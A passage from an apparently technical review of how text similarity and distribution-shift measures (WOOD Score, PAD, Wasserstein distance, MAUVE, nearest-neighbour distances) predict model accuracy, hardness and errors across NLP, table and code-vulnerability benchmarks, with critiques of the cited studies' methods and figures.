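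A score that rewards generalization should predict how models rank on data from other sources. Mishra and Arunkumar's appendix contains a result of this kind, which they do not discuss. The models were trained on SST-2, and their overall WOOD ranking on SST-2 is identical to their accuracy ranking on IMDb. Plain accuracy on SST-2 orders seven of the 45 pairs of models differently from accuracy on IMDb, so the weighting appears to have corrected all seven.

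This result would strongly support the method if it held up, but there are two reasons to doubt it. With seven bins instead of the overall score, eight pairs are out of order, which is slightly worse than plain accuracy. The match may also be a copying error. In the appendix tables for another of the paper's scores, four of the six columns are identical for SST-2 and IMDb, although the two datasets should give at least slightly different rankings. Checking the result would require repeating the experiment with more models and datasets.

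The other scores in the 2021 paper define difficulty differently. WSBias gives more weight to items that simple classifiers get wrong, and WMProb bases the weights on each model's own confidence. Eight models changed rank on IMDb under WSBias and six under WMProb. The definition of difficulty also affected which model came first. RoBERTa-large stayed first under WMProb, but under WSBias either BERT-base or RoBERTa-large came first, depending on the weights.

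Mishra and Arunkumar built a tool that lets users choose the scores, bins and weights, and redraws the ranking to match. In a questionnaire, 32 experts from nine companies estimated that the tool would reduce their development and testing effort by an average of 41%. The questionnaire covered all three scores, so the estimates provide little information about the WOOD Score in particular.

### Similarity as a measure of hardness

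A benchmark's designers might want to know which items are hard before anyone has labelled them. Mishra, Arunkumar and colleagues (2022), in *'Hardness' of Samples Need to be Quantified for a Reliable Evaluation System*, proposed the task of scoring each unlabelled item's hardness from 0 to 1, and suggested using its STS with the training data. They argue that people can often judge how difficult a question is without knowing the answer. They also object to measuring hardness with a trained model, because an item that is easy for that model may be hard for another. This objection also applies to similarity, because if hardness varies from model to model, no single score for an item can be right for all of them.

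The experiment reversed the roles of the two film-review datasets, using IMDb as the training data and SST-2 as the foreign data. Errors rose as similarity fell for the transformers on both datasets, and for the word2vec models on IMDb. Mishra and colleagues do not claim this pattern for the other models, and their appendix shows cases where it did not hold for BERT-base and RoBERTa-large. They suggest that transformers may make better use of memorised training data. They also suggest adding word, bigram and trigram overlap to make the measure more reliable.

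The WOOD Score, with three bins, weights of 1 to 3 and a penalty for wrong answers, changed the rank of nine models on IMDb and three on SST-2. The IMDb ranking also changed more in the 2021 paper, where IMDb was the out-of-distribution dataset. The score may therefore respond to something about IMDb reviews, perhaps their length, as well as to unfamiliarity. But the comparison is uncertain because one sentence in the 2022 paper describes the similarities as computed against the SST-2 training set.

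Mishra and colleagues also propose using similarity in place of confidence in selective answering, where a system withholds an answer when its confidence is low. With a similarity score, the system could decide whether to answer without running the model. In their results, models were more confident in correct answers when similarity was high, and this relationship was clearer for transformers than for other models.

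Wrong answers showed the opposite relationship, as they had in 2020, with higher confidence on dissimilar items. A user doesn't know which answers are wrong, so similarity can't simply replace confidence. But the opposite relationship may be an advantage, because a similarity threshold might catch a confident mistake on a dissimilar item that would pass a confidence threshold. The evidence consists of averages over groups of items, so similarity may still be a poor guide to any single item.

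Some practical uses don't require such precision. Mishra and colleagues suggest that a team could pay annotators to label only the items with a similarity below 0.7, since a model already trained for the task would learn little from the rest. The team could also ask experts to write new items with a similarity below 0.5 if the benchmark has few of them. It would need to adjust these cut-offs for each encoder.

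Similarity failed as a measure of hardness in one later study of a different task. *Text-to-OverpassQL* (2023) tested models that turn plain English requests into queries for OpenStreetMap, a public map database. When its authors grouped the test items by their closest match among the training requests, they found, to their surprise, that a fine-tuned model did best on the least similar group. Similar examples were still useful for the task. On the same development data, GPT-4 produced queries with exactly the right results 25.4% of the time with five random training examples in its prompt, and 40.4% with five similar ones.

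Grouping the items by the similarity of the correct query to the training queries worked much better and separated easy from hard items most clearly. The fine-tuned model's queries returned exactly the right results for 33.9% of the whole test set but only 18.7% of the hardest third. GPT-4's score fell from 38.9% to 22.2%, which was still higher than the fine-tuned model's. Performance on this task depended on whether the model had seen a similar answer. But computing that similarity requires the correct answer, so the method no longer works without labels.

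Disagreement between models is another measure of hardness that needs no labels. *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* (2022) trained several image classifiers and scored each image by how much their predictions differed. Images with high disagreement contributed most to the loss of accuracy on foreign datasets. This method reflects what models have learned, but it requires training several of them, and it misses images on which they all make the same mistake.

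### What the weights assume

A weighted accuracy is the accuracy a model would have on a dataset in which the items with higher weights were more common. With three equal bins and weights of 1, 2 and 3, the WOOD Score corresponds to a dataset in which half of the items come from the least similar bin and a sixth come from the most similar. This is useful to someone who expects such a mix, but for other users it may be no better a guide than plain accuracy. Similarity itself doesn't determine that the weights should be 1, 2 and 3. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026), a review of the field, concludes more generally that the right way to split data depends on the purpose of the evaluation.

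The mix also has to contain the right kind of unfamiliar item. A test item may be dissimilar because it is garbled or has the wrong label, and the score then penalizes models most for failing on the benchmark's worst items. The sentence "the battery never lasts all day" gets a low weight because it resembles a training review, although it tests well whether a classifier has learned more than a shortcut. Mishra and colleagues recommend adding such slightly edited items, known as contrast sets, but the WOOD Score would give many of them little weight.

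They also acknowledge that the dissimilar items in a dataset may not represent foreign data well. Items from one source tend to be similar in style, topic and length, and reweighting them can't add a style that the test set doesn't contain.

Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues tested a related idea on seven language tasks in *We Need to Talk About Random Splits* (2020). They aimed to split each dataset so that the test set was as far as possible from the training set in Wasserstein distance. Finding the best such split is computationally infeasible, so they approximated it by repeatedly picking a random item and using its nearest neighbours as the test set. They then compared performance on these test sets with performance on new samples from similar sources, such as tweets from the following day.

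In four of the seven tasks, even these distant test sets overestimated how well models would do on new samples. One task was to detect whether someone had swapped two neighbouring words in a sentence. The model made 81% fewer errors than random guessing on random splits and 71% fewer on distant splits, but only 45% fewer on new samples. The choice of test set could also change how models ranked. Removing one layer from a model that labels parts of speech made it worse on random splits but better on the new sample.

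Søgaard and colleagues conclude that reweighting existing data can't estimate the true difference between two systems. Their experiment doesn't fully establish this, because they tested particular splits and not every possible set of weights. It does show that the items furthest from the training data may still be easier than new data of the same general kind. But the distant splits came closer to performance on new samples than random splits did, with a mean squared error of 0.011 versus 0.030. This gives some support to Mishra and colleagues' view that giving dissimilar items more weight is better than weighting all items equally.

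The ranking could also change with a different encoder. The 2022 paper used a BERT model through the spaCy library, the 2020 and 2021 papers do not name their encoder, and none of the three compares encoders. Picking the encoder with the best STS results may not help. In *Why is sentence similarity benchmark not predictive of application-oriented task performance?*, Abe, Yokoi and colleagues (2022) challenge the assumption that an encoder that does well on STS will also do well in applications.

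The weights are also hard to use on leaderboards, because they depend on the training data. All ten models in these experiments had the same task-specific training set, but the transformers had also been trained on large collections of other text, which the similarity measurements did not include. If competitors use different training sets, the organisers must either weight the items differently for each model, which makes the scores hard to compare, or choose one reference set, which may not match any model's training data. Only a reference set is possible for models whose training data is undisclosed.

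Other researchers do not appear to have adopted the WOOD Score or tested it independently. The closest successor is *ILDAE* (Varshney, Mishra and Baral, 2022), written by two of the WOOD Score's authors and a colleague. *ILDAE* provides difficulty scores for evaluation items and reports results on the correlation with performance on out-of-distribution datasets, which is the comparison needed to test the WOOD Score. *WOOD* is also the name of a separate method by Wang, Sun and colleagues (2021), which uses Wasserstein distance to train image classifiers to detect out-of-distribution images. It doesn't reweight benchmarks or compare texts.

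## Predicting a drop in accuracy on a new dataset

Weighting a benchmark requires labels for its items, but a team that plans to use a classifier on texts from a new source often has none. The team would like to know how far accuracy will fall before paying anyone to label the texts. The theoretical bounds can't give a useful figure because they contain quantities that nobody can estimate without labels. Researchers have instead trained models on one dataset, tested them on others, and checked whether accuracy falls further on datasets that are less similar to the training data.

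### Fitting a line to earlier drops

*To Annotate or Not?* (Elsahar and Gallé, 2019) was an early large-scale test of predicting accuracy drops from measures of shift. Its method assumes that a team has labelled test sets from a few sources other than the new one. The team measures the shift and its classifier's loss of accuracy on each test set, then fits a straight line relating the two. Suppose a classifier trained on book reviews loses 4, 7 and 10 points on three product categories whose shifts are 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. The line rises by 3 points for every 0.1 of shift, so the team would predict a drop of 8.5 points for a new category with a shift of 0.85.

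Elsahar and Gallé used reviews from 21 Amazon product categories, Yelp and IMDb. Training on one of these 23 sources and testing on another gives 506 possible pairs. They also tested part-of-speech tagging (labeling each word as a noun, a verb and so on) with 8 sources and 56 pairs. Their models were LSTMs, a kind of neural network that transformers have since largely replaced, so the exact figures are now mainly of historical interest.

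One of their measures of shift was the proxy A-distance (PAD), the estimate that Ben-David and colleagues compute from the error rate e of a second classifier, trained to tell the two datasets apart. Elsahar and Gallé leave out the factor of 2, so

PAD = 1 − 2e.

This version runs from 0 to 1. *TMT* (2025), a paper on image segmentation, keeps the factor of 2, so values from different papers may not be comparable.

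Computing PAD requires only the texts, but PAD is also affected by differences that don't matter for the task. For example, product names make it easy to tell kitchen reviews from book reviews, but a good sentiment classifier doesn't use them. Elsahar and Gallé therefore proposed a variant, PAD*, in which the classifier that tells the datasets apart receives the last hidden layer of the task model instead of the text. If the task model has discarded the product names, they can't raise PAD*. However, computing PAD* requires access to the task model's hidden layer.

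They compared both measures with two others. The first was the fall in the model's average confidence from the old source to the new one, with and without calibration (rescaling the confidences to match how often the model is right). The second was reverse classification accuracy, in which the task model labels the new texts and a second model trains on those labels. The shift is measured by how much less accurate the second model is than the task model on the old source.

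The table gives the mean error of the predicted drops, in percentage points. The last column comes from a stress test that the next subsection describes.

| Basis for the prediction | Sentiment | Part-of-speech tagging | Sentiment with added tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean drop on the other sources | 5.20 | 1.06 | 4.35 |
| PAD | 2.51 | 1.24 | 4.35 |
| PAD* | 2.15 | 0.89 | 4.60 |
| Confidence | 2.85 | 0.89 | 2.88 |
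| Calibrated confidence | 2.67 | 1.12 | 2.81 |
| Reverse classification accuracy | 2.88 | 1.08 | 3.63 |

For sentiment, PAD* had less than half the error of always guessing the mean drop, and its largest error was 4.64 points, compared with 12.77 for guessing the mean. Plain PAD, which needs only the texts, did nearly as well on average. Combining all the measures in a regression did not help, as it had an error of 2.22.

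The results for tagging were much weaker. PAD, calibrated confidence and reverse classification accuracy all did worse than guessing the mean drop. The drops varied so little that guessing the mean was off by only about one point.

An average error of 2.15 points is useful, but if a classifier is 85% accurate on a new source, an estimate from about 175 randomly chosen labelled texts from that source has about the same average error. Elsahar and Gallé found that labelled test sets from only three other sources were enough for acceptable predictions, but each of their test sets contained 1,000 reviews. The method therefore makes most sense for a team that already has such test sets or has to assess many new sources with the same classifier.

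### Irrelevant differences and the direction of the shift

Elsahar and Gallé tested how irrelevant differences affect the measures by adding one tag to the start of every text from the training source and another to every text from the new source. The tags don't affect whether a review is positive, but they make the two datasets trivial to tell apart. PAD rose to 1 for every pair of sources. A line fitted to identical PAD values can only predict the mean drop in accuracy, so PAD's error was exactly the same as the error from guessing the mean, 4.35 points.

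PAD* did slightly worse still, at 4.60 points. This surprised Elsahar and Gallé, because a sentiment model should learn to ignore the tag. They found the problem was worst in shallow models. In a two-layer model, the tag was still easy to detect in the last layer. In a five-layer model, PAD* again varied between pairs, perhaps because the deeper layers had removed the tag. The error of the confidence measures hardly changed.

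Real data contain many such tags. Elsahar and Gallé mention the "To:" line in newsgroup messages, and a company's standard email footer would have the same effect. PAD is especially vulnerable because it cannot exceed 1. In the original test, its values already lay between about 0.65 and 1, meaning the second classifier was wrong about fewer than a fifth of the texts. Embedding distances may be more robust to an added tag, since one extra word moves the average vector of a long text only slightly, but Elsahar and Gallé did not test them.

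They also found that the relationship between shift and drop differed from one training source to another, so a line fitted to a classifier trained on books may give poor predictions for one trained on kitchen goods. This is partly because PAD, like most distances between datasets, is the same in both directions, while the drop depends on the direction. In Pokharel and Agrawal's question-answering results, performance fell 35 points from SQuAD to news questions and rose 11 points in the other direction, although the Wasserstein distances were similar, at 0.0041 and 0.0046.

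Some of the asymmetry arises because datasets differ in difficulty as well as in familiarity. One way to separate the two is to compare the model with one trained on the new source. On SQuAD, the model trained on news questions scored 0.77, and the one trained on SQuAD itself scored 0.86. Unfamiliarity therefore lowered the score by about 9 points, a drop hidden by the easier test set.

### Four similarity measures on twelve datasets

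Pokharel and Agrawal first surveyed how 18 papers used the terms "out-of-domain" and "out-of-distribution". Eleven trained on one dataset and tested on another for the same task. Of these, six called the test data out-of-domain and five called it out-of-distribution. Three papers used two parts of a single dataset, and the other four used both arrangements or a mixture of them.

Half of the surveyed papers used accuracy to measure how the data differed. Pokharel and Agrawal also treat a model's performance as a fairly reliable sign that data are out-of-distribution, and look for a text measure that could replace it. This approach equates a change of source with a loss of accuracy, but the IMDb classifier did not lose accuracy on Yelp reviews.

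The experiment covered four tasks with three datasets each:

- sentiment classification (IMDb, SST2 and Yelp);
- multiple-choice questions (SciQ, CommonsenseQA and QASC);
- questions whose answer is a passage in a given text (SQuAD, news articles and trivia);
- natural language inference (MNLI, WNLI and QNLI).

Within each task, the researchers cut the datasets to the same size so that size could not affect the results. They trained BERT on each dataset and tested it on all three of the task's test sets. For each of the twelve training sets, they calculated the correlation between the model's three scores and the test sets' similarity to the training set.

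They concluded that Wasserstein distance was the most promising measure, because its rank correlation had the right sign for 10 of the 12 training sets. For Pearson correlation, they considered Wasserstein distance and cosine similarity acceptable in 9 cases each. Jensen–Shannon distance did worst.

Each rank correlation depends on only three pairs of test sets. Counting the pairs in their published figures gives a more detailed comparison:

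| Measure | Embeddings | Training sets with the right sign (of 12) | Pairs in the right order (of 36) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein distance | Universal Sentence Encoder | 10 | 23 |
| Cosine similarity | word2vec | 8 | 21 |
| MAUVE | GPT-2 | 7 | 21 |
| Jensen–Shannon distance | word2vec | 6 | 18 |

A measure unrelated to accuracy would get about 18 of the 36 pairs right. Wasserstein distance did better than that, but it got only two more pairs right than cosine similarity and MAUVE. The measures also used different embeddings, so even a clear lead might have come from the encoder.

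### How much the twelve cases show

With three test sets and no ties, Kendall's τ can only be −1, −1/3, 1/3 or 1. A perfect distance measure would have a τ of −1, since accuracy should fall as distance rises. In eight of the ten successful cases, Wasserstein distance had a τ of −1/3, so it ordered two pairs of test sets correctly and one incorrectly. Its ranking was perfect only for QASC, and for SciQ it was correct apart from a tie.

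A random ranking would get the sign right half of the time. If the twelve cases were independent, it would get ten or more right about 2% of the time. But Wasserstein distance was the best of four measures, and the chance that at least one of four random rankings would do this well is roughly 7%. The cases also aren't independent, because each dataset appears in three of them.

Much of the success comes from an easy part of the problem, because one of the three test sets always has the same source as the training data, and models usually do best on it. In practice, a team knows which data came from its own source and is more likely to ask which of two outside datasets will cause a larger drop in accuracy. Ranking the two by Wasserstein distance gave the correct answer for 7 of the 12 training sets, which is about what would be expected by chance.

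In the published figures, text similarity was also too close to chance to be of much use in choosing between two training sets for a given test set. The model whose training set was more similar to the test set scored higher for 7 of the 12 test sets and lower for 4, with one tie. Comparing training sets this way is fairer than comparing test sets, because the difficulty of the test set stays the same.

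Noise may have hidden a stronger relationship. Each similarity came from only twenty texts per dataset. The accuracies for natural language inference are also uncertain, because the test sets contain only 146 items, which gives a standard error of about 4 points at an accuracy of 57%. The model trained on MNLI scored 0.57, 0.56 and 0.54 on its three test sets, so the order of these scores is little better than random. The model trained on WNLI scored 0.42 on its own test set, which has two possible answers, so it had probably learned nothing useful, and no measure of distance could be expected to predict the order of its scores across datasets.

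Text length may have distorted some similarities too. The short reviews in SST2's test set had a lower cosine similarity to SST2's training reviews (0.66) than the long IMDb reviews did (0.77). The model was much more accurate on SST2's test reviews, so cosine similarity ranked the two datasets in the wrong order. An average of many word vectors varies less from text to text than an average of a few, so long texts tend to look more alike.

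### Possible errors in the published figures

Four of the sentiment accuracies are hard to believe. The model trained on IMDb scored 0.17 on SST2, and the one trained on Yelp scored 0.19. The model trained on SST2 scored 0.21 on IMDb and 0.16 on Yelp. The task has two classes of about equal size, so random guessing would score about 0.5. A model that is wrong about 80% of the time must separate positive from negative reviews quite well but assign them the opposite labels.

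The most likely explanation is that SST2's labels were reversed relative to those of the other two datasets. With the labels corrected, the four accuracies would be 0.83, 0.81, 0.79 and 0.84. These are close to the 0.86 and 0.87 that Pokharel and Agrawal report between IMDb and Yelp. They also fit better with the much smaller changes in accuracy that Arora and colleagues found between SST-2 and Yelp. This is still an inference, and although Pokharel and Agrawal promise to release their code, their paper gives no link to it.

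The correction would hardly change the rank correlations. It reverses the order of only one pair of test sets, so Wasserstein distance would have 24 pairs in the right order and each of the other measures would have one fewer than before. But the correction would greatly change the size of the drops. Moving from IMDb to SST2 would lower accuracy by 7 points instead of 73. For the model trained on Yelp, the Pearson correlation between Wasserstein distance and accuracy would go from 0.03 to −0.48. A line fitted to the published accuracies would therefore give a far too large estimate of the effect of distance on some datasets.

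The Wasserstein distances, which run from 0.003 to 0.008, also look wrong because they are too small. The Universal Sentence Encoder produces vectors with a length close to 1, so two sets of twenty different reviews would normally be much further apart. This could happen if the program compared texts in pairs, treated the coordinates of each embedding as an unordered list of numbers, and measured how much the two lists differed. The paper doesn't explain the calculation, so this too is an inference. If it is correct, the results are not for the distance between datasets defined earlier, and the best-performing measure in the study remains untested.

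Pokharel and Agrawal call the measures promising, and leave it to future work to set a threshold and to check whether the results hold with other embeddings. Their results weakly support the idea that distance and accuracy are related, but don't provide a way to predict a drop in accuracy.

### Language models and real user prompts

*Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) is a much larger study that tested language models on prompts from real users. The prompts came from WildChat, a collection of conversations between people and OpenAI's models from April 2023 to May 2024. Seegmiller and Preum divided the English prompts by time, user type and place, which gave 192 pairs of a training set and a differing test set. User type depended on how early a person had joined and how many prompts they sent per day.

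They fine-tuned three open models from 2024, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on each of 27 training sets, producing 81 models. To separate unfamiliarity from difficulty, they compared each model with an "oracle", a copy of the same base model fine-tuned on data from the test source. GPT-4o judged which model gave the better answer to each prompt. The loss rate is the share of prompts on which the oracle won.

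Seegmiller and Preum measured shift with MAUVE and three other measures, using samples of 1,000 prompts from each side. A lower MAUVE means a larger shift. The averages were:

| Type of shift | MAUVE | Loss rate | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random samples) | 0.96 | not tested | not tested |
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| Type of user | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Place | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

The shift between types of user was smaller than the shift over time, but its loss rate was twice as high. The shift between places was far larger than the shift between types of user, but its loss rate was almost the same. The other three measures, based on embeddings, perplexity and overlapping word sequences, put the three types of shift in the same order as MAUVE, so the mismatch between the size of the shift and the loss rate is unlikely to be peculiar to MAUVE.

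Distance was more informative within one type of shift. As the gap between the training months and the test month grew, both the shift and the loss rate tended to increase. Among the shifts between places, training on prompts from Tokyo and testing on prompts from California produced an unusually small shift (a MAUVE of 0.54) and an unusually low loss rate (77%). Seegmiller and Preum call these patterns correlations, but their main results do not include a correlation coefficient, so it is hard to say how accurate a prediction would be.

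Seegmiller and Preum summarise the loss rates as a 73% average loss, which means that the oracle won 73% of the comparisons, perhaps by small margins, not that the quality of the answers fell by 73%. Two equally good models would each win about as often as they lost, so the loss rates of 44% and 37% for time indicate only a modest disadvantage. The oracle for a later month also trained on earlier months, so its training data partly resembled that of the model it was compared with. In the tests of users and places, the two training sets came from separate groups, which may explain part of the difference in loss rates.

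Even so, 88% to 1% is surprisingly lopsided for two models that share a base model and differ only in whose prompts they were fine-tuned on. One possible cause is that the same people wrote the oracle's training prompts and the test prompts. Seegmiller and Preum removed overlapping items, but they note that heavy users often reused a template. Both Massachusetts prompts printed in the paper ask for a "vividly detailed" story, and both Pennsylvania prompts ask for a script about college sport, so a few people may dominate some of the samples. The oracle would then benefit from training on near-copies of the test prompts. One example prompt from Paris is in French, so differences in language may also have enlarged the shift between places.

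Distance partly predicted drops in performance in another recent study. *A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection* (2026) measured the Wasserstein distance between kinds of human writing on ten features, such as the number of tokens and syllables. Three of the four most distant kinds of text had the largest drops in performance. However, most of the distance came from features related to length, which can itself affect a detector's accuracy.

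### When there is little to rank

A team may only need to know which of several new sources its classifier will label least accurately, so that it can label texts from that source first. Rammouz, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?*, studied this problem using tweets from 15 American cities, labelled as offensive or not, and Amazon reviews from 15 product categories. The classifiers included RoBERTa, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B.

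Their best methods used a second model to predict whether the classifier would get each text right, then ranked the sources by the share of predicted errors instead of by distance. On the tweets, rankings from the language model Gemma-3-12B had an average rank correlation of 0.64 with the true accuracies. On the Amazon reviews, the best average was 0.39, from Llama-3.1-8B, and Gemma's fell to about zero.

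They also included a baseline called "semantic drift", which had average correlations of 0.04 on tweets and 0.30 on reviews. Despite its name, it compares the text of the predicted label with the text of the possible labels, not the test texts with the training texts, so its poor results are not evidence against text similarity.

Rammouz and colleagues explain that the Amazon categories were harder to rank than the cities because their accuracies were closer together, and this explanation does carry over to text similarity. Accuracy on the reviews averaged 70%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between categories, compared with 2.8 points between cities. When Rammouz and colleagues artificially widened the gaps in accuracy between sources, the rank correlations rose from about 0.2 to 0.8. Part of the problem is sampling noise. Each Amazon category had 3,000 reviews, and if all of them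 were used for testing, an accuracy of 70% would have a standard error of 0.8 points. Noise would then account for over a quarter of the variance between categories, and no method could predict that part.

A low correlation can therefore mean either that a distance is poor or that the accuracies were nearly equal. The same applied to part-of-speech tagging in the experiments by Elsahar and Gallé. A high correlation can make a distance look better than it is if a study includes one or two datasets that are obviously unlike the training data. The prediction error in percentage points, compared with the error of guessing the mean, is easier to interpret than a correlation alone.

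### A stronger result on tables

The highest correlation in recent work comes from tables of data rather than text. In *TABMF*, Kamel, Atienza and colleagues (2026) adapted models already trained to make predictions from tables into an encoder that turns a whole table into a single vector. They trained the encoder on synthetic tables to place different samples of rows and columns from the same table close together, and those from other tables further away.

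One test used nine tasks from TableShift, a benchmark in which each task has a test set similar to the training data and a shifted one. For each task, the researchers measured the cosine distance between the encoder's vectors for the two test sets and compared it with the published drop in accuracy, averaged over many types of model. The rank correlation between distance and drop was 0.933 for one version of the encoder and 0.917 for another. It was 0.733 for a standard set of hand-designed statistics and −0.15 for an older learned encoder.

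Kamel and colleagues warn that nine tasks are too few to show that one encoder is better than another. The difference between 0.933 and 0.917 equals the effect of swapping two neighbouring tasks in the ranking. An approximate 95% interval for the higher figure runs from 0.7 to 0.99, so the relationship is probably real in these tasks, but its strength is uncertain. Kamel and colleagues report how well distance ranks the tasks, but do not test whether it predicts the size of a drop.

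Unlike comparisons of texts, the encoder takes the correct answer for every row as part of its input, so it can respond to changes in how often each answer occurs or in which answer goes with which kind of row. But a team that has the correct answers for the new data could measure its model's accuracy directly instead of predicting it.

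## Predicting which items a model gets wrong

A company that wants to send doubtful messages to a human reader needs to rank individual messages by how likely its model is to get them wrong. An accuracy estimate for the whole dataset can't provide that ranking. Distance from the training data might provide it if models make more mistakes on distant items and the difference is large enough to be useful.

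### Test sets split by overlap with the training data

Early studies sorted the test items of a benchmark by their overlap with the training data and compared a model's scores on the resulting groups. Elangovan, He and Verspoor (2021), in *Memorization vs. Generalization*, did this with fine-tuned BERT models. They removed very common words, counted the remaining words in each text, and scored each test item by its cosine similarity to the closest training item. They then divided each test set into four groups of equal size:

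| Task and score | Least similar | Second | Third | Most similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding gene names (F1) | 75.4 | 79.8 | 82.1 | 85.9 |
| Finding names of chemicals (F1) | 91.3 | 93.8 | 95.6 | 97.3 |
| Film reviews, SST-2 (accuracy) | 92.8 | 93.2 | 94.1 | 92.9 |
| Articles on protein interactions (accuracy) | 88.8 | 82.7 | 79.5 | 77.3 |

Higher overlap was clearly associated with better results for gene and chemical names, but it made almost no difference for film reviews. One likely reason is that shared words are a poor guide to sentiment. For example, the training review "good movie" and the test review "it's still not a good movie" received a perfect similarity score.

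On the protein articles, accuracy fell as similarity rose, although the F1 score rose slightly, from 57.6 to 59.8. Elangovan and colleagues suggest that the mix of answers explains this. Half of the training articles described an interaction but only 17% of the test articles did, and the test articles that did were somewhat more similar to the training data than the rest. A trend across distance groups can therefore reflect differences in how common each answer is.

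The model made errors even on some texts that had exact copies in the training data. When Elangovan and colleagues grouped the gene-name texts by fixed similarity thresholds, F1 was 87.1 for similarities between 0.5 and 0.75 but 78.5 above that. The group above 0.75 had only 47 texts, and most of its drop in recall came from six that had exact copies in the training data.

Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020), in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, found much larger differences on trivia and search-engine questions. They had annotators check 1,000 test questions from each of three datasets for paraphrases in the training data, and found them for 28% to 34% of the questions. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers on one dataset, Natural Questions:

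| Model | Repeated question | New question, answer seen in training | Answer not seen in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| FiD (searches Wikipedia) | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 |
| T5-11B (answers from memory) | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 |
| BART (answers from memory) | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| Copying the answer to the nearest training question | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |

BART did no better overall than the program that copied answers. These models are all old, but the table shows how much a single accuracy figure can hide. In *Challenges in Generalization in Open Domain Question Answering*, Liu, Lewis and colleagues later divided the new questions into those that combine familiar elements in new ways and those about unfamiliar entities.

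Lewis and colleagues used the correct answers to define their groups, which made the groups easier to tell apart than those in the study by Elangovan and colleagues. A repeated question had to have the same answer as its match, which rules out pairs like the two film reviews. Because this method needs the answers, a team could not use it to sort unlabelled questions. Difficulty may also explain part of the difference, since Lewis and colleagues note that common answers, such as countries, will be rarer among answers not seen in training.

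### Vulnerable and patched code

Ievtushenko and colleagues ran a more detailed test on program code. Their classifiers had to decide whether a function written in C or C++ contained a security flaw. Every vulnerable function in the dataset was paired with its patched version, which often differed by only a few tokens. The researchers collected 12,190 pairs from three existing datasets, covering seven classes of memory and resource errors, and kept 8,065 after cleaning. When a pair was longer than 1,500 characters, they cut it to the changed lines and up to eight lines of context. A real security tool could not do this, because the location of the flaw would not be known in advance.

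The test set had 845 pairs in five groups:

- random pairs from the same pool as the training data (28.2%);
- new pairs whose class of error and type of repair both occurred in training (18.9%);
- pairs with a familiar class of error but a new type of repair (21.1%);
- pairs from projects that were absent from training, such as the database PostgreSQL (17.5%);
- flaws disclosed in 2024 (14.3%).

To define types of repair, a program clustered the changed lines by their character sequences.

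Two of the classifiers were fine-tuned from CodeBERT, an encoder with 125 million parameters, and the third from Qwen2.5-Coder, a language model with 7 billion parameters. Their accuracies were 60.5%, 61.4% and 62.7%, compared with 50% for guessing. The rest of the analysis mostly concerns the 61.4% classifier, which was also trained with a contrastive loss that pulled together the representations of functions with the same label.

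Ievtushenko and colleagues first looked for the distance that best separated the last three groups from the first two. They varied the encoder, its layer, the number of neighbours k, and whether they whitened the embeddings (rescaled them to have equal variance in every direction). The best average AUROC, 0.739, came from CodeBERT without fine-tuning, at layer 3 with whitening and k = 1.

The number of neighbours mattered most. The best AUROC was 0.721 with three neighbours, 0.676 with ten and 0.598 with a hundred. Ievtushenko and colleagues explain that a function is familiar if it matches even one recurring piece of training code, so averaging over more neighbours adds irrelevant ones. Unseen projects were an exception, and their best result was at k = 3. Without whitening, the best AUROC was 0.710. A simplified Mahalanobis distance, which ignored correlations between dimensions, reached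 only 0.547.

The choice of layer had less effect. Layers 1 to 12 all scored between 0.700 and 0.739. Layer 0 scored exactly 0.500 because the researchers used the vector of a marker token that is the same for every input, and at layer 0 this vector contains no information about the code. Fine-tuned encoders reached 0.735, which gives little support to the authors' view that fine-tuning makes the distance a worse predictor, though it may do more damage in the last layers.

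The researchers chose the settings from over 400 combinations using the same test groups that they then analysed, so the best result will be somewhat too high. The bias in the AUROC of 0.739 is probably small, because neighbouring layers did almost as well and the AUROC fell steadily as k grew. But another team could not assume that layer 3 and k = 1 would be best for its own data.

### Why a large drop in accuracy can go with a weak ranking

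With these settings, Ievtushenko and colleagues sorted the 1,690 test functions by distance and divided them into tenths. The 61.4% classifier's accuracy fell from 0.834 in the nearest tenth to 0.479 in the farthest, and the share of patched functions it wrongly called vulnerable rose from 0.167 to 0.631. Each tenth has 169 functions, so the standard errors of the two accuracies are about 3 and 4 points, too small for chance to explain the difference.

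Yet distance ranked the classifier's errors with an AUROC of only 0.593, where guessing would give 0.5.

The two results are compatible because the nearest and farthest tenths contain only a fifth of the functions. Accuracy was 71.6% over the nearest three tenths and 53.4% over the farthest four, which implies about 62% for the three in between. Of every 1,000 functions, the numbers right and wrong would then be:

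| Distance | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest 300 | 215 | 85 |
| Middle 300 | 186 | 114 |
| Farthest 400 | 214 | 186 |

The farthest group contains nearly half the errors but also over a third of the correct answers. Comparing every wrong function with every right one, and counting pairs from the same group as half, gives an AUROC of 0.59, almost exactly the published value.

Having only two possible answers also limits how well any distance can predict a classifier's errors, because the classifier is right half of the time even when it guesses. Suppose the classifier always gets some functions right and guesses on the rest. It would have to guess on 77% of them to reach an accuracy of 61.4%. A distance that perfectly separated the guesses from the rest would still have an AUROC of only 0.69, because it couldn't distinguish lucky guesses from unlucky ones. To do better, a distance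 would have to pick out functions that the classifier gets wrong more often than right. Compared with this limit, 0.593 is a better result than it first appears.

The paired design makes errors even harder to predict. The published rates imply that the classifier gave both functions in a pair the same answer about 64% of the time, so it got one right and one wrong. The two functions are nearly identical and lie at similar distances from the training data, so distance is little help in identifying the misclassified one. This would be less of a problem in a dataset of unpaired texts.

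Ievtushenko and colleagues conclude from the pairs that the classifier systematically misjudges repairs after a shift. It got both functions right in 39.5% of the familiar pairs, but in only 22.5% of pairs with new types of repair, 19.8% of later pairs and 18.9% of pairs from unseen projects. Two independent guesses would both be right 25% of the time. But a classifier can also score below 25% by overlooking the repair, because it is never right on both functions when it gives them the same answer. On the later code, the classifier was usually right when it did distinguish the two versions. The published rates imply that it was right on both functions in 24 pairs and wrong on both in about 6.

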